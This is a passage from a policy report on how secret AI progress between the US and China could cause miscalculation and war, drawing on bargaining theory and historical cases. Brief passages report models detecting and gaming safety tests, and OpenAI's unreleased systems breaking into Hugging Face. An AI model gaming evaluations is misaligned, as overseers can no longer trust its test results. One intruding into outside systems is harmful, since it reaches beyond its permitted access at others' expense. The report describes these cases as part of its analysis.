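Many people had thought China was much further behind. In 2024 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt estimated the American lead at two to three years (Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). According to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the conventional wisdom was that the United States had a decisive advantage, partly because its companies could afford so much computing power. After DeepSeek released R1, Schmidt called the company's rise a "turning point" (Telecomlive's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt may have got America-China AI arms race*).

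OpenAI's estimate was much more accurate. Before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who worked on OpenAI's relations with the national security agencies, told a conference that OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. According to The Washington Times, she called this a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

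Evidence of DeepSeek's progress had been available. Heim and Huang point out that DeepSeek had published results from a preview of R1 in November. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek’s Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* quotes the chief scientist of an American start-up, who told the Financial Times in mid-2024 that an earlier DeepSeek model's architecture was "very unique" and let it match leading American models at lower cost. CSIS judges that even R1's performance and low cost fitted existing trends, and that DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

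People who judged China's AI by its chips were right that China was behind in chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power to get the same results. But these observers wrongly concluded that China's models must be years behind. Nearly all of DeepSeek's innovations were in algorithms and model design, which can't be measured by counting chips.

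Commentators still disagreed after R1's release. Some dismissed the model as Chinese propaganda, although researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results. Others decided that large stocks of advanced chips no longer mattered. CSIS rejects both views.

DeepSeek is only a partial test of whether outsiders would notice a hidden lead, because it was catching up with known American achievements. It still surprised Washington, even though it published its methods and let anyone download its models. A company that kept its best work internal would give outsiders much less evidence of its progress.

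### Why nobody can count AI like missiles

An analyst who counts a rival's missiles learns something important about what the rival could do in a war, because each missile is a separate object that changes little from year to year, and twenty of one type can carry about twice as many warheads as ten. Counting copies of an AI system would reveal less. A company can start as many copies as its chips allow, stop them the same day, and improve them all at once with one software update. Their military value also depends on the task, since a million copies of a model that cannot find a submarine may be no better at finding one than a single copy.

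Counting chips instead leaves several unknowns, and the errors multiply. Suppose an analyst is estimating how much effective computing power a rival has for research, and the hardware estimate is as uncertain as the one for Horinger, where the highest plausible figure is about four times the lowest. If the share of computing power that goes to research could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, that adds a factor of two. Not knowing whether the rival's algorithms are a year more advanced adds a factor of three. The highest estimate is then about 24 times the lowest. All three errors are unlikely to be at their extremes together, but two competent analysts could easily disagree by a factor of five.

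Rendall and colleagues expect states to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so both sides could enter a war thinking they had a good chance of winning. They add that a state might not know its rival had already broken into its computer networks. That state could count its own forces correctly and still overestimate what they could do.

### How well does the owner know its own systems?

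Even the leader can misjudge its own progress from its tests. Once the best models get almost everything right on a benchmark, the benchmark is saturated and can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. Developers then need harder tests to see the difference.

Other benchmarks measure the wrong thing. OSWorld tests how well AI can operate a computer, but Epoch AI (2025) found that many of its tasks were simple and that success often depended on interpreting ambiguous instructions. A model could score badly because it misunderstood the instructions, or score well and still fail at longer, harder work.

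Some abilities are discovered only after release. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems for an OpenAI model already on the market. Its accuracy on one test rose from about 18% to 79%. The model already had this ability, but the standard way of asking did not reveal it. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, and Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in doing so.

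A leader may therefore misstate its own strength by honest mistake. It might tell its rival in March that its best model cannot break into a certain kind of military network, then discover in June that the same model can do so with better tools. The rival would have good reason to suspect a lie. A leader could also overstate its strength if one of its companies trusted an inflated test score and announced a breakthrough that needlessly frightened the rival state. If both states agreed to admit inspectors, they could check that the leader had reported its test results honestly, but they could not be certain that the tests had found everything the model could do.

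## Why would the work be kept secret?

Companies and governments deliberately hide much of what a rival state cannot see, though not always because of that rival. A company may hide its progress from competitors, regulators or the public, which also leaves foreign states unsure how far it has got.

| Motive | Whom companies would keep in the dark | Whom governments would keep in the dark |
|---|---|---|
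| Fear of theft | Competitors and foreign spies | Foreign spies |
| Fear of spurring others to race | Competitors | The rival state |
| Fear of attack or sabotage | The rival state | The rival state |
| Fear of public backlash | The public and legislators | The public and legislators |
| Fear of regulation or nationalisation | Their own government | – |
| Military surprise | – | The rival state |

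### What companies fear

A finished model is a file of numbers, so a thief who copies the file gets the result of years of work. Methods are even easier to steal. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares them to the strategies of trading firms. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. An American AI company would guard its methods from other American developers even if it had no foreign rivals.

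Results can be sensitive even when they don't reveal the methods behind them. News that one laboratory had automated its research might make competitors race harder. In the AI Futures Project essay that estimated release delays, Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear this, along with a public backlash and enemies who might try to stop them.

Companies also have recent reasons to fear government control. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at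 the government's request. OpenAI previewed the model's abilities for the government before the launch, but another company might conclude that it should show officials less.

Kokotajlo thinks even the most power-hungry company leaders would tell the White House about an AGI project. If an employee exposed a project the president knew nothing about, the president might shut it down. A president who already knew, and who had agreed to help protect the project from China, would see the employee as a traitor. On this view, the company and a few officials would keep the secret, mainly from Congress and the public.

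### What governments fear

A government has more to lose from theft than any one company does. Aschenbrenner worries most that China could steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and start its own, which would wipe out the American lead. A government might also worry that news of a breakthrough would push its rival into a crash programme.

A government that fears attack has reason to hide when its AI work will reach a decisive stage, because a rival that knew the date would know how long it had left to strike. The government cannot hide a large data centre, but it can try to hide how close the work inside is to that stage.

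Surprise is especially valuable in cyber operations, because a flaw in an enemy's network is useful only until the enemy finds and repairs it. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an August news report, American officials were testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said shutting down its use would have been "unilateral disarmament". A government with such a tool would want to hide which networks it could enter.

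Officials may also keep the work secret for domestic reasons, such as fear of a panic over jobs or of the legislature cutting off funding. Kokotajlo notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

Observers abroad would find it hard to tell these motives apart. If an American company stopped publishing test results because it feared regulation, Chinese intelligence might conclude that the Pentagon had taken over the project.

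### When does it pay to reveal a capability?

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a new tank, which still works after the enemy has seen it, with the United States' success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept this success secret because the Soviets could respond, for example by making their submarines quieter. They did respond after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

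But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this is too simple for a long peacetime competition, in which a state may gain more from impressing its rival than it loses in military advantage. The choice depends on whether the rival could respond with countermeasures and whether the state has other ways to do the same job. One way to write the trade-off is that a state should reveal a capability if:

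political gain > chance of a countermeasure × share of the capability that the state cannot replace × military value

Suppose a capability has a military value of 100 and revealing it would bring a political gain of 30. If the rival has an 80% chance of countering it and the state could not replace 90% of the lost value, the expected loss is 72, so the state should stay silent. If the chance of a countermeasure is only 20%, the expected loss falls to 18 and the state should reveal the capability. It should also do so if the rival would probably respond but the state could replace most of what it lost. To a good first approximation, then, a state gains from revealing a capability only if its rival cannot then counter it, though replaceable capabilities are an exception.

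Two American decisions from the early 1980s illustrate why a state has more reason to hide a capability when its rival could easily counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

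A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this to get the political benefit without giving up the military one. American officials apparently managed it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked but feeding them misleading details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that partial disclosure can provoke a rival into spending money on defences against something it only half understands.

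### What would an AI leader hide?

An AI lead has several parts, and the theory recommends different treatment for each.

| What the leader could reveal | How the rival could respond | What the theory suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre | By building its own, over years | Reveal it |
| A better training method | By copying it, perhaps within weeks | Hide it |
| One flaw in the rival's networks | By repairing it | Hide it |
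| A general ability to find such flaws | By improving its defences, slowly and incompletely | Reveal the ability, hide the flaws |
| An intelligence explosion in progress | By racing, stealing, sabotaging or attacking | Hide it while the rival can still respond |

An explosion in AI progress is dangerous because a state that learns its rival is about to pull far ahead might respond with force, rather than with technical countermeasures as in the submarine example. The leader would therefore have most reason to hide its progress before its lead became decisive, and might reveal it afterwards, when the rival could do nothing. A rival that understood this could not treat silence as evidence that it was safe.

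Fast progress also gives the leader a reason to be more open. If it will have a much better model in two months, it loses little by showing what today's model can do, because it can soon replace any advantage it gives up. This reasoning doesn't extend to the method that produces the improvements, because a rival could keep using it.

AI developers can show an ability without revealing the method behind it more easily than the makers of stealth aircraft could. If an unreleased model finds a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check it, and the proof contains no instructions for building the model. But a government that merely claimed to have a superhuman AI hacker would meet the disbelief that Green and Long expect for unproven claims. It could prove the claim by breaking into something, but the victim would then learn about the flaw and might treat the demonstration as an attack.

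Holmes points out that concealment can also make a weapon worse, because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. An internal model would be used heavily for AI research but perhaps never for running a military campaign. A government that had hidden such a model might overestimate its value in war.

### AI workers make secrecy cheaper

Large secret projects usually need many people, any of whom may talk. Google's staff and the press learned about Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China, and Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo argues that AGI would let AI research continue with fewer people than those projects needed. In that case, perhaps only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do.

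An AI worker does not go home, change employers or talk to friends about its work. The company that owns it can record everything it does, give each copy only one piece of the problem and erase its memory afterwards. Even a dictatorship would struggle to impose such controls on human scientists without making them less productive. The company could also use AI to monitor its remaining human employees and decide which documents each may read.

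A secret is much harder to keep when more people know it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any given month, the chance of at least one leak within six months is 99.8% when a thousand people know and about 16% when thirty do.

These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to talk and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. In reality, an alarming discovery would give people more reason to speak out, and foreign intelligence services would concentrate on the thirty. People have announced the arrival of AGI many times, so to persuade the public, a leaker would also need documents or examples of what the system had done.

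AI systems working on a secret project can also reveal it. Outsiders learned something about OpenAI's unreleased systems because those systems broke into Hugging Face. A developer must decide whether its AI should report wrongdoing to the authorities, and Kokotajlo fears that a tiny group would settle this and other questions in private.

### What makes secrecy difficult?

Money is the main obstacle to secrecy for a private company. AI research is expensive, and investors want to see products, customers and growth. A company could keep its best model for research and sell a weaker one, but it would lose customers if a competitor sold something better. This pressure weakens as the lead grows, because a company two years ahead could sell an old model and still have the best product on the market.

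Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish or work on famous products, but this matters less once AI does most of the research. Outsiders can still see data centres, but they can learn little from them about the software inside. Kokotajlo concedes that secrecy would fail if AGI had to learn from millions of customers during training, though he doesn't expect that it will.

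Protection against foreign intelligence services would slow the work down. Aschenbrenner thinks it would require data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like secure military bases. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for handling secrets, and more than one person would have to approve any code before it ran. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also says that companies are far from this standard and that reaching it would slow research a lot, including research on safety. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a task force of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of top-level security within three years.

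A company and its country may weigh the delay caused by security differently. If security slows research by 10%, it sets progress back about 1.2 months each year. For a country with a six-month lead that theft would erase, a year of security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. But a single company would fall 1.2 months behind its American competitors, while the whole country shared the benefit. Aschenbrenner concludes that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security.

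A government project would face much less of the commercial pressure because it would not need customers or private investors. In *The Project*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expects the main developers to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The developers had not merged by December 2026. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely such a project is, but cites a RAND finding that private companies may need government help to protect their models from determined states.

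### Would secrecy be wise?

Aschenbrenner argues for much stricter secrecy. He wants to protect the weights of finished models and the methods used to build them, and he thinks protecting the methods was already urgent in 2024. He estimates that better algorithms made computing power about three times as effective each year, so stealing a few years' worth of methods could help China as much as a cluster ten times larger. He also thinks the United States would have time to make superintelligence safe with a lead of one or two years, but would have to rush with a lead of only one or two months.

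Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. In late 2026, the public gap between American and Chinese developers was a matter of months. Leaks might explain why the gap was smaller than he expected, but so might Chinese skill, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's work suggests that skill explains at least part of it. If Chinese developers would find many of the methods anyway, secrecy gives American developers less time than he hoped.

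*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his account helps create the danger it describes. If American leaders treat AI as a contest for national survival and keep the work secret, Chinese leaders have more reason to do the same.

Kokotajlo used to fear openness because he thought news of AGI would intensify the race and someone careless about safety might win it. He had changed his mind by 2025, because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway and the Chinese government to find out through spying and hacking. Secrecy would then keep AGI hidden from the American public but not from Beijing, just as the Manhattan Project was hidden better from Congress than from Stalin. It would also leave a few dozen people to judge, without much outside help, whether the most powerful systems in the world were safe.

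He proposes that companies keep the weights secret but report the best test scores of their internal models, explain publicly why they consider those models safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study them under monitoring. Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with weights and methods, so a government could in principle follow much of both men's advice.

The two kinds of information are harder to separate in practice, because some of the best evidence of how fast a laboratory is moving may also show others how to move faster. Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence illustrate this problem.

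Both of Kokotajlo's assumptions about rivals could be wrong. China may not be racing for superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Beijing had not yet grasped what AGI would mean. If so, an announcement could still make China race harder. A spy might also learn that research had accelerated but not how far it had gone, which could frighten Beijing without letting it judge how much time it had left. Kokotajlo's claim that secrecy would keep the public and most safety researchers ignorant is better supported, since it does not depend on how good Chinese intelligence is.

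Secrecy can also confuse the government that imposes it. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many players were not cleared to know about the most secret weapons. The organisers asked them to trust that the weapons would work, and one participant called the weapons "magic pixie dust". A diplomat in an AI crisis might likewise have to negotiate without knowing how strong the American programme was. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends protected channels for staff in a government AGI project to report dangers, and a board of experts with the power to stop training. These measures would help the project's leaders learn of problems, but would not inform a rival.

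### Secrecy in 2026

American companies and officials already practised several kinds of secrecy in 2026. Mills reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI favoured keeping future frontier models internal because they doubted that anyone could release them safely. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withheld a model over safety concerns would create the same hidden lead as one that withheld it to surprise its competitors.

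On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three also said they feared that the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. Whichever account is right, a company can hide a lead more easily if its employees are afraid to talk to evaluators.

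The government's main step was *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It orders a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

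The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The White House still withheld the framework after finishing it in August. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini reported that only a select group of companies would know the details (*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

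Classifying the tests makes sense because foreign rivals could otherwise learn which hacking abilities most worry American intelligence. It is less clear how hiding the rest of the framework hurts China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said that the arrangement depends on companies that want the government's goodwill, which Chinese developers do not need. The secrecy has mostly kept information from Americans. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages in September after a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, with nearly all of them blacked out. Democrats were still seeking answers in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement to settle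 the matter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government may not learn much about a hidden lead through Trump's AI framework. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). A model that a company used only for its own research might never get close to release.

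China's best-known restrictions are on people. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. The United States has also restricted people to keep knowledge from leaving with them. Its controls on Mythos briefly cut off access for foreigners, including some who had helped invent the model.

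## How does hidden strength lead to war?

When one state hides its strength, its rival may offer it too little in negotiations, and the stronger state may then fight for more. This can happen even if both governments are rational and neither wants a war. This explanation comes from bargaining theory and long predates concerns about AI.

### Why would rational states ever fight?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war harms both sides and both would be better off agreeing to the same outcome beforehand. Lin-Greenberg's MIT lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, use a lawsuit to show why both sides gain from a deal. One driver sues another for $40,000 and has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. On average, the trial would bring the first driver $14,000 and cost the second $34,000, so both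 should prefer any settlement between those two figures.

The same arithmetic applies to states. Suppose that A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 100, such as influence over a region, and that A would win a war with probability p. Then:

least A will accept = 100 × p − A's cost of war

most B will give up = 100 × p + B's cost of war

Fighting leaves the two states with less in total than a peaceful deal would, so there is always some bargain that both prefer to war. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A would win half the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Both would then prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 60. Fearon assumes that the states can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. Some prizes look indivisible, but he points out that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

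The bargain can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each were certain of victory, each would demand at least 90 of the 100 at stake, and no split could satisfy both. But two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from private information. They could then avoid war by sharing what they know. Fearon concludes that ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational states. Something must also keep them from telling each other the truth, and he argues that each can gain by lying.

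### A worked example

Suppose B does not know whether A's secret AI programme has produced a jump in capability. If it has not, A would win a war half the time, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A, and it accepts any offer of at least 40. If it has, A would win 80% of the time and demands at least 80 − 10 = 70. B thinks a jump is 20% likely and can make one final offer.

| B's offer to A | If A is ordinary (80%) | If A has made the jump (20%) | B's average |
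|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A accepts, B keeps 60 | A fights, B's war is worth 10 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 |
| 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |

B has no reason to offer anything between 40 and 70, because that would give an ordinary A more than it needs and still not satisfy a stronger one. B therefore offers 40, which leads to war one time in five. B's reasoning is sound, but the result is still a miscalculation, because B would have offered 70 if it had known about the jump.

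In this example, the stronger side starts the war because the weaker side, B, underestimates it and offers too little. The stronger side loses nothing from B's ignorance, since it gets 70 whether it fights or settles. B ends up with 10 instead of the 30 it could have kept.

B keeps gambling until it thinks a jump is more than 60% likely. If q is the probability of a jump, offering 40 is worth 60 − 50q to B, which falls below 30 when q passes 0.6. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, give the general rule, with the costs of war expressed as a share of the prize:

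threshold = rise in A's chance of winning ÷ (rise in A's chance of winning + both sides' costs)

Here that is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the jump would raise A's chance of winning to 95%, the safe offer would have to concede more, so B would gamble until it thought a jump was 69% likely. A more destructive war has the opposite effect. If each side would lose 30 from fighting, B would make the safe offer once it thought a jump more than 33% likely, so states with nuclear weapons should gamble less than this example suggests.

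Below the threshold, greater suspicion does not lead B to offer more. If B correctly puts the chance of a jump at 50%, it still offers 40, and war follows half the time. At 61%, it offers 70 and there is no war.

A's demand depends on how strong A believes it is. If A wrongly thought that its new AI gave it an 80% chance of winning the war, it would still turn down an offer of 40. Doubts about whether AI can bring such a military advantage are therefore only partly reassuring.

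### Why can't A simply announce its jump?

If B offered 70 whenever A announced a jump, an ordinary A would announce one too and gain 30. B would soon learn to ignore such announcements. Fearon shows that in a simple model of this kind, statements that a state can make without any sacrifice do not change the risk of war.

German leaders reasoned this way in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

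To be believed, a state has to do something that a weaker state would not do, such as mobilising troops at great expense. In the example above, spending money would not be enough, because an ordinary A would gain 30 by passing for a strong one and might be willing to spend more than the strong one. A needs to do something that is easy with the new AI and very hard without it.

A feat that only the new AI can perform would meet this test. But a feat such as a mathematical proof would not show B how A would do in a war. A military demonstration could expose A's methods or help B to respond, a drawback that Green and Long describe for other secret capabilities. If B repaired the network flaws that A had revealed, A's chance of winning might fall from 80% back towards 50%.

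Japan had a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. It repeatedly offered compromises, but the Tsar made no real concessions because he and his advisers did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

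According to Fearon, almost all historians who have carefully studied the Russo-Japanese War think Japan would have settled if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. The war is the closest historical parallel here to a hidden AI jump, though Japan's military improvement took ten years and foreigners could see some of it.

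Fearon suggests that a rising power may seek a conflict because nothing else will convince others of how strong it has become. A state with a secret AI advantage might be tempted to use it against a minor opponent for the same reason.

### Why the strong may prefer to look weak

So far A has wanted B to know about its strength. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explains why A might hide it instead. Revealing strength can get A a better deal, but if the talks fail, B will be better prepared to fight.

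His main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950, American commanders believed that about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops in North Korea. China had in fact moved in more than 300,000 soldiers. They had orders to hide from aircraft during the day, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. The UN forces launched an offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

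If China wanted to stop the Americans from occupying the North, it might have done better to show its army openly. Slantchev argues that China hid its troops because an open deployment might have failed to deter them and would have exposed the troops to superior air power. He admits that his model leaves out the domestic politics of both countries and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. Other historians believe that China wanted to fight, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation.

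The worked example can show the incentive to look weak. Suppose B could prepare for the new AI if B learned about it before the fighting started. Preparing would lower B's payoff by 5 and cut the stronger A's chance of winning from 80% to 65%. War against a prepared B would be worth 65 − 10 = 55 to A, so B could offer 55 once it knew of the jump. If A says nothing, B offers 40, and A can refuse and fight an unprepared enemy for an average gain of 70. A therefore does better by hiding its strength and going to war than by revealing it and making peace.

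B would not prepare just in case, because with a 20% chance of a jump, preparation would save it an average of only 0.2 × 15 = 3, less than the cost of 5. If preparation instead cut A's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, it would save B at least 6 on average, and B would prepare whatever A said. Slantchev similarly finds in his own model that the more a successful deception would hurt the victim, the less often the strong side attempts it, because the victim takes precautions on weaker suspicions.

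These figures assume that B makes the final offer. If A made it instead, A might get more than 70 by revealing its strength, so it would have less reason to hide. In Slantchev's model, the strong side makes the demand, and it pretends to be weak only some of the time.

Deception can also mislead the deceiver. In a normal crisis, a state that sees its rival take bold risks may conclude that the rival is stronger than it thought. A state that has been pretending to be weak cannot draw this conclusion, because its own pretence may have emboldened the rival. The two sides are then even less likely to correct their estimates before they fight.

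### What a fast take-off changes

In the worked example, A's strength stays fixed while B decides, but in a fast take-off A's strength could change between intelligence reports.

Suppose B's spies correctly report on 1 January that A has not made a jump, and that A then has a 15% chance of making one each month. The probability that A has made the jump is 28% after two months, 48% after four and 62% after six. If B allowed for this, it would give up gambling after six months and offer 70. If B still relied on the January report, which by then would be out of date, it would offer 40, and war would be more likely than not.

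In reality, B would not know the monthly chance. If it were 5% instead of 15%, the probability after six months would be only 26%, and offering 40 would still be B's best choice. B's decision depends on the speed of A's research, which is even harder to observe from outside than A's current strength.

A fast take-off would also make past tests of strength less useful. States learn about each other from earlier wars and crises, and from which threats turned out to be bluffs. Fearon notes that a state can earn a reputation for honest warnings if it faces similar situations often enough. If A had just acquired a new kind of military power, it would never have faced a similar situation. If A had accepted 40 last year and refused it this year, B could not tell whether A had become much stronger or was bluffing.

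Russia misjudged Japan in 1904 partly because it took too little account of a decade of Japanese reform. During a fast take-off, a government that took too little account of a rival's recent AI progress could be just as wrong after a few months.

In the example, B could avoid war by assuming the worst and always offering 70. But every ordinary A would then receive 30 more than it could have won by threatening war, and B's leaders would have to justify this at home without proof that any jump had happened. The offer also prevents war only if A will be satisfied with 70. If A's AI kept improving, A could demand 90 the next year.

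### Would a rational state see the war coming?

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay reject the common idea that wars happen because both sides expect to do well. They illustrate their objection with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. If both were willing to play only with a 4 or more, a 4 could at best tie, so they would wait for a 5. The same reasoning rules out a 5. That leaves only a 6, but two sixes tie and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so neither agrees to play.

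A rational state should treat its enemy's willingness to fight as evidence that its own chances are worse than it thought. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war if both sides must choose to fight and either can choose a peaceful settlement instead.

Fey and Ramsay's argument weakens the worked example somewhat. When A turns down 40, B learns that A has made the jump. B would now rather offer 70 and keep 30 than fight a war worth 10 to it. Fey and Ramsay say that if the two states have a hotline, one of them will use it. On their view, the war in the example happens because B cannot make a second offer, even though B stopped being optimistic when A refused the first.

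Slantchev and Tarar reply that B cannot always learn enough from a refusal. Suppose A might also have made a smaller jump that gives it a 65% chance of winning. After A refuses 40, B knows only that A has made some jump. If B thinks the smaller jump is much more likely, it will offer 55 next, and an A with the larger jump will refuse again.

Slantchev and Tarar's more important reply is that if B were known to use the hotline to raise its offer after every refusal, an ordinary A would refuse 40 as well. They also consider a side that is content with the present situation and can always prevent war by reopening talks. That side would never concede anything, because its rival, unlike a real state, could not attack without its consent.

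Part of this dispute is about what counts as mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay accept that private information can lead to war in other ways, including through a risky offer like B's, but they do not call this mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar count the risky offer as one of the ways in which mutual optimism causes war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay consider models in which either side can start a war alone. They conclude that mutual optimism in these models is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war.

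If A has a hidden AI lead, whether the dispute ends in war may depend on whether B has the chance to make a better offer after A refuses the first. A dispute that lasted months would give B time to wonder why A kept refusing. But if A's advantage depended on surprise, A would have good reason to strike before B discovered the lead.

### Do commitment problems matter more than ignorance?

States can also fight when neither has misjudged the other, because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

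Two states can go to war even when each knows the other's strength, if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if B did. To prefer peace to attacking, A needs at least 55 (65 − 10) and B needs at least 50 (60 − 10). That adds up to 105, so no division of the prize would satisfy both, and more information would not help.

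Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. Leaders in 1914 apparently thought this advantage was great, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons for years. States with new AI weapons might not have a similar period of peace to reassure them.

He thinks that fear of a rival's future strength has mattered more often. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fey and Ramsay suggest that this fear may also explain Germany's decisions in 1914 better than mutual optimism does, because its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted to fight Russia before it became stronger.

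Fearon also offers evidence against part of his own theory. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders who saw a rival stand firm in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that their own side was less likely to win. He knew of no clear case. Leaders often changed their minds about how willing a rival was to fight, but apparently not about how strong it was. He suspects that many disagreements about strength arise because wars are hard to predict, even for well-informed analysts.

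His observation weakens the case that hidden strength often caused past wars. It is less reassuring about a fast take-off, because leaders who didn't treat a rival's refusal as a warning would be more likely to blunder into war with a state that had secretly made a jump in AI.

The two causes can also work together. Fearon thinks Germany was more willing to risk war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing power, and that mistaken beliefs about what Russia and Britain would do made the risk greater than it looked.

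## Why attack a programme that may not exist?

A state may attack a suspected programme without proof because it fears it will be too weak to act by the time it has proof. It might prefer to fight now even if it knew exactly how strong its rival would become. Secrecy adds the danger that the state will attack a rival that was not becoming stronger.

### Why would a fully informed state fight?

The reason to attack is that a rising rival cannot commit to keeping today's bargain once it is stronger. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this can cause a war if power shifts far and fast enough.

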